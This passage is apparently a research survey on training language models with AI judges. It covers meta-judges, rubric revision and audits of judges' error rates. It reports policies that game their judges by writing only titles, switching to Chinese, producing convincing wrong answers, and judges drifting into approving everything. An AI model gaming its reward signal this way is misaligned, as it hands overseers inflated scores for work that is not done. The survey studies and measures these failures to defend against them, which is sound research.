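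This procedure assumes that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one, which is also the best argument for meta-judging in general. Shao and colleagues add that language models need fewer examples to learn the easier task. But the check can only reject flaws that were reported wrongly, and the flaws a generator could exploit are the ones that no analysis reports. Running more analyses helps if their mistakes are independent. When each has a 10% chance of finding a certain flaw, eight will all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 only about 0.1% of the time. More analyses don't help if the verifier has never learned to recognise that kind of flaw.

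Shao and colleagues write that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they give no figures. Their contest results are more informative because mathematicians graded the proofs that the system had scored highest. The final model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof.

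That is direct evidence that the judge's high scores reflected correct proofs, though it covers only 24 problems and the best proofs from a long search. How often the verifier accepted wrong proofs during training, and so how far its scores were from the truth, remains unknown. The DeepSeek model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category of a larger test with 91 problems, but this is weaker evidence because the DeepSeek verifier did the grading, and only the DeepSeek model had been trained to score well with it.

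### A critic that learns from checkable tasks

DeepSeek's evidence and tasks were all mathematical. When Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model in 2025, it tried to apply evidence from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. For requests such as creative writing, K2 also acts as a critic, comparing its own answers in pairs against written rubrics. The resulting ranking provides the reward.

Moonshot AI first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 also worked on tasks with checkable results, and the company used K2's attempts to keep updating the critic. It hoped that learning which solutions work would also make the critic a better judge of essays and advice, and help it keep up with the policy as it changed. In this design, the checkable results take the place of a separate meta-judge.

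How much this helped is unknown. Moonshot AI has not described the update in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and has not reported the critic's accuracy or results for a run with a frozen critic. K2 did well on open-ended requests, ranking fifth in July 2025 on a public leaderboard based on blind human votes. Because people cast the votes, a bias shared by language-model judges cannot explain that rank. But K2 was a very large model that had gone through many kinds of training, so its rank is weak evidence about this one component.

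The rubrics show a limit to what checkable tasks can correct. Two rules target known tricks by forbidding an answer to open with praise for the user or to explain why it is a good answer. The second rule also discourages disclaimers and hedging, and another rubric favours a single clear recommendation. Moonshot AI acknowledges that K2 may therefore sound more certain than it should. This bias comes from the instructions, so a critic that gets better at following them will apply it more reliably. Unit test results can't correct it because they don't measure how much doubt an answer, such as medical advice, should express.

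### A meta-judge that rewrites the rubric

A meta-judge can revise a faulty rubric. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) did this in *Toward Evaluative Thinking* with a method called Meta Policy Optimization (MPO). They trained a small policy, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO), using scores from a much larger prompted judge. They did not train the judge or the meta-judge, and only the judge's instructions changed.

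At regular intervals, MPO's meta-judge reads a sample of prompts and answers, the judge's scores, the current rubric and, where a task has them, reference solutions. It looks for scoring errors and loopholes, proposes a revised rubric for each sampled answer, and merges the proposals into one. MPO is only a loose example of using outside evidence, because on most tasks the evidence came from larger models outside the loop, with no human labels or correct answers.

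For essay writing, the researchers tested MPO against three fixed prompts: the simple one MPO started from, one written by experts, and one that GPT-4o had refined before training. GPT-4o then compared the essays. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a row.

| Judge | MPO, 72B meta-judge | Simple prompt | Expert prompt | Prompt refined by GPT-4o | Untrained policy |
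|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 1168 | 984 | 1084 | 970 | 794 |
| 72B | 1244 | 1111 | 706 | 1050 | 889 |

The 706 result is a clear case of the policy exploiting the judge. With the expert prompt and the 72-billion-parameter judge, the policy learned to write only a title instead of an essay, and the judge often gave it 4 or 5 points out of 5. GPT-4o rated this policy below the untrained one. Two repeat runs also failed. With the smaller judge, the same prompt produced the best of the fixed-prompt policies, so neither careful instructions nor a larger judge guaranteed protection against exploitation.

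Policies trained with MPO also learned tricks, such as writing only titles, writing very short essays, or switching to Chinese, but later revisions of the rubric stopped this. This is better evidence that MPO curbs exploitation than a win rate is, because the researchers saw specific tricks appear and then disappear. But these runs can't be compared directly with the collapsed run, because MPO started from the simple prompt, and training with that prompt fixed did not collapse either. Starting MPO from the expert prompt would have shown whether revisions can rescue a run that otherwise fails.

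As training went on, the rubrics became longer and stricter. The judge gave the same essays lower scores with later rubrics, the opposite of the inflation in Meta-Rewarding. Keeping the judge's weights fixed rules out one cause of drift, and Kim and colleagues instructed the meta-judge to look for loopholes and separate levels of quality more finely. They did not compare the scores with human ones, so it is unclear whether the stricter rubrics were also more accurate.

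MPO also beat a prompt that earlier researchers had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. With the 72B judge, it led by 61 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons.

On other tasks the results were mixed:

- **Ethical judgments.** MPO's policy agreed with a community's verdicts on real-life dilemmas 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the simple fixed prompt. The verdicts played no part in the reward, so this is fairly independent evidence.
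- **Summaries.** MPO's summaries overlapped most with human-written ones, but GPT-4o preferred those from the policy whose prompt GPT-4o had refined. Kim and colleagues suspect that it favoured answers shaped by its own rubric.
- **Mathematics.** MPO solved 50.4% of problems, and the best fixed prompt 49.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

Mathematics was the only one of these tasks in which correct answers contributed to the reward. The judge scored by exact match half the time, with or without a meta-judge revising its rubric, so the small difference between the two setups does not show how much correct answers help. The difference may be small because a meta-judge has less to add when half the reward is already reliable. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that general rules help little when each problem needs its own chain of reasoning.

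Several systems from 2026 build on the idea of repairing the rubric. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes rubrics with loopholes from rubrics that fail to cover a new trick, and argues for updating rubrics as tricks emerge. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric before training, on the grounds that most safeguards act on the policy and leave a faulty rubric unchanged.

### Preference labels against self-generated rewards

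MPO and Kimi K2 leave open how much a judge gains from labels. The most useful comparison comes from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *URPO*, who varied the training data of a single model that serves as both policy and self-judge. They started with Qwen2.5-7B before any instruction training and combined up to three kinds of data:

- Maths and coding problems, with a reward for correct solutions.
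- Questions with several answers already ranked by people or by other models. The model scores the answers, and its reward is Kendall's tau between its ranking and the given one.
- Open-ended requests. The model writes eight answers to each and scores them itself, and those scores are the rewards.

The table shows each resulting judge's accuracy on RewardBench. "Chat Hard" consists of pairs chosen to mislead a judge.

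| Training data | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.64 | 46.60 | 65.81 | 50.84 | 57.22 |
| Checkable problems and self-judged requests | 76.40 | 48.90 | 61.35 | 62.91 | 62.39 |
| Preferences and self-judged requests | 93.16 | 71.71 | 88.65 | 85.30 | 84.70 |
| Preferences and checkable problems | 94.69 | 73.68 | 87.36 | 84.88 | 85.15 |
| Preferences only (separate judge) | 96.65 | 63.82 | 86.89 | 86.84 | 83.55 |

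Without preference data, the judge improved by only five points over the untrained model. Every version with preference data scored at least 21 points higher than that, whatever else was in the mixture. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model starting from scratch cannot become a reliable judge on self-generated rewards alone. The result is stronger than they suggest, because the judge in the second row also learned from correct answers to maths and coding problems.

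The URPO conclusion applies to models without instruction training. Qwen's instruction-trained version of the same model scored 78.50 without URPO. Meta-Rewarding also started with an instruction-trained model and then fine-tuned it on examples of judging, so its supposedly unlabelled loop built on a good deal of human guidance. The URPO experiments don't measure how much fresh labels would improve a judge of that kind. Some of the preference datasets also contain rankings by other language models, so not all the labels are human.

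Lu and colleagues cite their combined model's RewardBench score of 85.15 as evidence that it judges better than the separate reward model it replaces, which scored 83.55. But the 1.6-point lead is within the margin of error for a test of about 3,000 pairs. The model that scored 85.15 also never judged its own answers in training, because its data contained no open-ended requests. The policy results they highlight come from a model trained on all three kinds of data, and the paper doesn't give that model's RewardBench score. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 44.84%, compared with 42.24% for a policy trained with the separate judge, which is also a small difference.

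RewardBench scores can also be a poor guide to how a judge performs in training. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies in which reward models' test scores did not correlate with the quality of the policies trained with those models. *EvoRS* (2026) argues that researchers must also test a judge on answers sampled during training, as the policy changes. The URPO experiments did not include this test.

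Training a judge on labels doesn't remove this problem. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that give only a verdict with judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason first. Policies trained with the verdict-only judges generally reached higher quality ratings. One hypothesis in the paper is that the reasoning judges had learned reasoning that fitted the training labels but became unreliable as the policy moved away from them. Even the better policies developed odd habits. One highly rated policy began 94% of its answers with the same line.

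### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones?

Kimi K2's design depends on such a transfer, and the second row of the URPO table comes closest to testing it. Accuracy rose by 12 points on reasoning pairs and 11 on chat pairs, so some of what the model learned carried over. But accuracy hardly changed on the misleading pairs, and it fell by more than four points on safety. The self-judged requests in the same mixture may have contributed to any of these changes. Unexpectedly, a judge trained on both preference data and checkable problems was ten points better on misleading chat pairs and two points worse on reasoning than the judge trained on preferences alone.

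Meta-verification will probably transfer only partly from proofs to open-ended judgments. A meta-verifier can check an alleged flaw in a proof by looking at the cited line, but it has no such test for whether an essay is engaging. Some parts of an open-ended judgment are factual, though, and researchers have begun to check those. *MetaRubric* (2026), which revises rubrics in response to the policy's errors, includes a test that deletes the passage for which a judge awarded credit. Sometimes the judge still awards it. One such undeserved award can move an answer from below its group's average to above it, so that training reinforces the answer.

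*Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) uses outcomes as outside evidence for retraining a judge. The policy answers questions about long documents and extracts the passages that support its answer, and the judge scores those passages. As the policy improves, the researchers retrain the judge on the judgments that are consistent with the outcome. This gives the judge feedback on a step that used to go unchecked, but only for questions with an outcome to compare against. The retraining could also teach the judge to approve of irrelevant passages when the policy guesses the right answer.

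In medicine and science, where many answers are open-ended, the outside evidence is usually a rubric. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes several 2026 systems that train a rubric writer together with the policy or the judge, and notes that rewards in specialised fields are still based on human records and standards. Rubrics make exploitation easier to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one judge supplies the reward and a panel of stronger judges scores the same answers with the same rubric. Any gap between their scores must come from errors by the training judge. The panel's members matched human graders about as well as human graders match each other, with F1 scores of around 80 out of 100. But the method cannot detect a policy that exploits flaws in the rubric itself, because the panel would reward those answers too.

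Two other recent papers claim progress without outside labels. In *Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning*, copies of one model criticise each other's solutions, and a critique earns a reward when it leads to a better solution. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a model learns to write rubrics that help a small frozen judge correctly rank pairs of the policy's own answers. Both methods reward a judgment for its effect instead of assessing its accuracy directly, which makes the reward harder to earn with inflated scores. They still need some way to determine which solution is better or which ranking is correct, and any error in that step affects the reward.

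The systems with outside evidence differ from Meta-Rewarding in too many other ways to show what the evidence contributed. DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier on expert labels, but it also gave the meta-verifier a narrower task and limited its influence on the reward. MPO used a much larger judge with fixed weights. URPO added preference labels without a meta-judge. The clearest evidence that labels help comes from the experiment on long training runs described earlier, in which correct answers for 1% of prompts prevented a self-evaluating model from collapsing. Meta-Rewarding could be tested similarly by having experts decide a small share of the comparisons between judgments, keeping everything else unchanged, and measuring whether the meta-judge still came to prefer the judgment with the higher score.

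## Do agreement and self-checks stop answers that only look correct?

Most experiments on meta-judging, consistency regularization and temporal anchoring did not measure whether the judge accepts more wrong answers as training goes on. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this by comparing a self-judge's verdicts with correct answers not used in training.

### An audit with hidden answers

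The problems came from GSM8K, whose arithmetic answers a program can check. Zhou trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and ran the main experiment on the 4-billion-parameter version. Each of the two iterations had four steps:

1. The model answers each of 128 training problems four times.
2. The same model judges every answer without seeing the correct one. It scores correctness from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as acceptance.
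3. An accepted answer and a rejected answer to the same problem form a preference pair.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

A program then compares the model's answers to 1,319 test problems with the correct ones. Because the correct answers never appear in a prompt or affect the reward, the model cannot learn to exploit this check.

Qwen3-4B can normally solve most problems of this kind. Zhou lowered its accuracy to about 21% by switching off its reasoning mode and asking only for a final answer and a short explanation. This left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. On a variant of GSM8K where the model was free to reason, it was 84% accurate.

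After training, the judge accepted 94% of the test answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Training raised the judge-truth gap by 0.23, to an average of 0.74 over three runs. Before training, the gap was already 0.51 because the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers.

In a control experiment, Zhou picked the preferred answers by exact match instead of by the judge's verdicts. The gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by three points, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's verdicts, not from DPO itself.

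The same model answers, judges and is trained in this loop, but every preference pair consists of answers, so it is never trained on judgments. The paper does not state whether the judge in the second iteration uses the updated weights. A separate test shows that the answers changed whether or not the judge did. Zhou had the original judge, with its weights frozen, assess the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, and with the 8-billion-parameter model it rose from 44% to 93%. Length doesn't explain the increase, because the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average after training than before.

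With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the same pattern appeared in three of five runs. The pass rate did not rise in the other two, so exploitation is not inevitable even when a judge is vulnerable to it.

### How large can the gap become?

Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $t$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's pass rate is

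$$p = a\,t + (1-a)\,f,$$

and subtracting the accuracy gives the judge-truth gap:

$$p - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,(1-t).$$

The first term comes from wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second from correct answers that it rejects. Since $f$ is at most 1 and the second term only lowers the total, the gap is at most $1-a$.

Before training, Qwen3-4B had $a = 0.209$, $t = 0.964$ and $f = 0.651$. The gap was therefore $0.791 \times 0.651 - 0.209 \times 0.036$, or about 0.51. If accuracy stayed the same, the gap could grow to at most 0.79, and training took it to 93% of that limit. Here is the same comparison in four settings:

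| Setting | Starting accuracy | Limit on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 0.68 | 0.62 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.11 | −0.04 | – |

The bound only restates that a judge cannot accept more than 100% of answers, so it isn't evidence of a judge's reliability. It does show where exploitation can grow. A poor judge can also have a small gap. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was only 0.09 because the policy made fewer mistakes.

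### Why agreement between judges did not close the gap

One obvious defence is to accept an answer only when several different models accept it. Zhou had other judges assess the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (self-judge) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
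| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

These figures come from the three-family panel's best run. Across three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

Llama and Gemma were not used in training, so the policy had not merely learned the quirks of its own judge. After training, all three families newly accepted 255 answers. For 117 of them, no judge had accepted the policy's earlier answer.

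Agreement failed mainly because each judge accepted so many wrong answers on its own, and only partly because the judges shared errors. If their errors had been independent, all three would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers ($0.906 \times 0.568 \times 0.918$). They actually accepted 55%, so correlation added about eight percentage points, and the panel was barely stricter than Llama alone.

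Using the panel's verdict as the training signal did not help either. When the policy's answers had to satisfy all three judges, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no role in this training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou also argues that no sensible way of counting votes can solve the problem. If every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it looks more plausible, then so is any voting rule in which an extra favourable vote never hurts an answer. This assumes that all the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility, which would not be true of a judge that ran a program to check the arithmetic.

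Other researchers have measured how strongly judges' errors are related. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on answer pairs with known labels. They converted the average correlation between errors, $\bar\rho$, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

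Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were individually much more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with an average of about 92% for each model alone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges from seven model families was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. These equivalent counts measure how much evidence a panel adds, not how often its majority is right.

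### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's own remedy is to make the judge solve the problem before it decides. The paper calls this de-anchoring, on the theory that a proposed answer draws the judge towards it. As a training reward, it works like this:

1. The judge receives the problem but not the policy's answer.
2. It solves the problem and commits to a final answer.
3. A program checks whether the policy's final answer matches the judge's exactly.
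4. A match counts as acceptance and anything else as rejection, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs.

Zhou also tried a version called commit-first for detecting errors. The judge can see the policy's answer but must write down its own before comparing the two.

Even when told to work out the answer for itself, the judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers after training. Commit-first reduced this to 1.2%. Hiding the policy's answer completely gave almost the same result on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

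A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only answers that exactly match its own can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The share of wrong answers it accepts therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so a judge following this method would accept at most about 7% of wrong answers. The instructed judge accepted 72% of them, so it cannot have been solving the problems independently and comparing answers as instructed.

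When the de-anchored (blind) judge supplied the training reward, it accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers over three runs. But the policy's accuracy at arithmetic stayed flat. Even training on the correct answers had produced only a three-point gain in this setting.

The experiment also gave the judge a large advantage. The policy answered with its reasoning switched off and got about 20% right, while the same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge. If the policy could reason as well as the judge, its remaining mistakes would more often be ones the judge also makes. Extra computation may also have helped the blind judge. In the Gemma experiments, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens (short pieces of text), while the blind judge, a Qwen3-4B model, could write 2,048 and use its reasoning mode.

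Having the judge commit to its own solution first can backfire when the judge cannot solve the task. Zhou tested this on programming problems by sampling 16 programs for each problem and selecting one that the judge accepted. Zhou then measured the gap between the judge's pass rate on the selected programs and the share that passed hidden tests. Committing first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

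Open-ended requests are harder still, because two good essays will not match. Even factual questions call for caution. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge without access to the source material wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer, but 54% when it also saw the question. According to the paper, the question led the judge to form its own idea of the correct answer and use that as the standard. A judge that must answer first could likewise reject a good answer for differing from its own.

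### Frozen judges and judges that change

Keeping a judge's weights fixed prevents judge drift but not exploitation. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K against separate, frozen judges that answered only yes or no. Wang directed the project, while Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments and wrote the manuscript. These are the results for the half-billion-parameter policy after 150 steps of GRPO, each averaged over two to four runs:

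| Frozen judge | Accuracy, before to after | Answers accepted, before to after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B | 33% to 2% | 62% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 33% to 9% | 68% to 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 33% to 25% | 57% to 91% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 33% to 33% | 47% to 58% |

The gaps in the first two rows exceed the limit that Zhou calculates from starting accuracy. At a starting accuracy of 33%, that limit is 0.67, but the gaps reached 0.98 and 0.91 because the policy's accuracy collapsed. Zhou's version of the limit assumes that training leaves accuracy unchanged, as it did in the Qwen3 experiments.

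None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge gained more than four points on average at any check. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even with this reward, so only its steep losses count as evidence against the judges.

Accuracy during training can be misleading even when researchers know the correct answers. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points in 50 steps. Its accuracy when it always chose the most likely next word rose by only 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from no change. The policy was mostly producing its existing best answers more consistently.

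Larger judges from the same family were harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely in how easily they were fooled. Errors also transferred between judges less than in Zhou's experiments, and those that fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled a Llama judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also reports better results with a stronger judge. On HealthBench, a separate test of medical answers, a policy trained with the weaker judge had lost a quarter of its peak gain by step 450, while one trained with the stronger judge was still improving.

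If the judge shares its weights with the policy, it can also become more lenient during training. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had a model check its own answers against a list of requirements and rewarded it for the share it judged satisfied. The reward rose, but accuracy on IFEval, a program-scored test of following precise instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400. They call this "always-yes collapse" because the judge comes to approve almost everything. Their remedy trains the judge on labelled examples and penalises it for approving everything. A similar checklist reward from a separate learned judge raised IFEval accuracy by up to 11.1 points.

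Self-judging held up better for software agents in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026). The self-judge compared pairs of attempts at the same programming task. Its agreement with Kimi K2.5 stayed at an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7, with some decline later in training, while performance kept improving. But Kimi K2.5 can also be wrong, so the two judges may agree on some of the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated verifiers, describes experiments in which policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to fool the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality.

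Occasional access to correct answers may not be enough to prevent this. Correct answers for 1% of prompts rescued the self-evaluating model described earlier, but *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that a collapsing run needed a perfect verifier in place of the faulty one on every second step. Making that replacement on every tenth step helped runs that had stopped improving.

### What the audits imply for the three remedies

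None of these audits tested Meta-Rewarding, CREAM or Temporal Self-Rewarding. They do identify weaknesses that each method could share.

The audits strengthen the earlier objection to CREAM, that successive versions of one model can agree on the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues found that two Qwen judges differing only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. If Qwen, Llama and Gemma all accept a wrong answer, two versions of the same model may well accept it too. However, Zhou's judges accepted or rejected single answers, while CREAM ranks several by implicit reward. CREAM also limits how confident the policy can become, which could slow exploitation even when some labels are wrong.

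Meta-Rewarding's meta-judge reads an answer and two judgments of it without first solving the problem. If reading an answer makes a judge more likely to accept it, the meta-judge may be swayed too and prefer the judgment that approves a plausible mistake. Having the meta-judge commit to its own answer first would naturally combine the two methods, but Zhou did not try it.

The frozen-judge results matter for temporal anchoring because they show that staying fixed does not by itself make an earlier model a safe judge. They are less relevant to Temporal Self-Rewarding, where the current model judges and the earlier one supplies the rejected answers.

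The slowly updated teacher in Zhang and colleagues' Co-rewarding-II is closer to Zhou's blind judge, since it answers each question without seeing the policy's attempt. A majority vote by the current policy also avoids judging a proposed answer, but it did not prevent the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting produced lasting improvement only in models specialised for mathematics. Zhou trained with the de-anchored reward for only two iterations, so its stability over long training is unknown.

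### A judge that matched its tuning cases

Before using a judge for training, developers can compare its scores with human ones, but a small sample can make the judge look much better than it is. The code-quality judge described earlier, from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, exactly matched human engineers' scores for 80% of the 15 software directories used to tune its prompt. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9% of the reference scores.

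Those percentages are 12 of 15 directories and 28 of 54. If the 54 include the 15 tuning cases, the judge matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

The drop looks like overfitting, but the source of the labels changed too. Human engineers scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labeled the rest. Some of the apparent errors outside the tuning set may be mistakes in that model's labels. The result also comes from single runs with one family of models.

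A second case from the same project is a clearer example of answers improving only in appearance. An optimizer rewrote a contract-checking agent's prompt so that its explanations used words the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding defects.

### Predicting exploitation before training

Researchers can use the same kind of audit to estimate the risk before training starts. Zhou multiplies the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts by the share that the policy gets wrong. For Qwen3-4B with its reasoning off, this gives $0.651 \times 0.791$, or about 0.51. Wang tested the score on eight combinations of policy and judge. The score's ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with how deeply each judge was eventually fooled, compared with 0.76 for the judge's initial ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Eight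 related cases are too few to show that Zhou's score is better.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit first. For each known kind of worthless answer, they measured how often the starting policy produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get the exposure for that kind of answer.

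Suppose the policy writes 256 answers in each training step. If 4% of them use one trick and the judge accepts 30% of those, about three worthless answers per step earn a reward. If 0.3% use a second trick and the judge accepts 90% of those, fewer than one per step does. Exposure predicts that the policy will exploit the first trick sooner, although the judge is much better at catching it.

The untrained policy produced such answers too rarely to test, only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts. Lyu and colleagues therefore added 14 kinds of trick at different rates to the data for an initial round of fine-tuning, so they could vary how often the policy used each one. They then ran 36 main GRPO experiments with seven judges, three of which were unaltered controls. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure was the first to be exploited. The first trick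 could be identified from the judge's acceptance rate alone in only six of them.

In six further runs with two tricks each, the predictions recorded before training were all correct. The policy exploited tricks only on hard problems, which fits Zhou's finding that the gap grows most when the policy makes many mistakes. On hard problems, an accepted trick is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly.

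Unlike a self-judge, the judges in this study could see the correct answer. The study tested only one policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter model working on mathematics. The method covers only tricks that researchers already know how to detect. It would not flag the fluent but wrong solutions in the audits by Zhou and Wang, because its detectors classify any answer with real mathematical work as an ordinary attempt.
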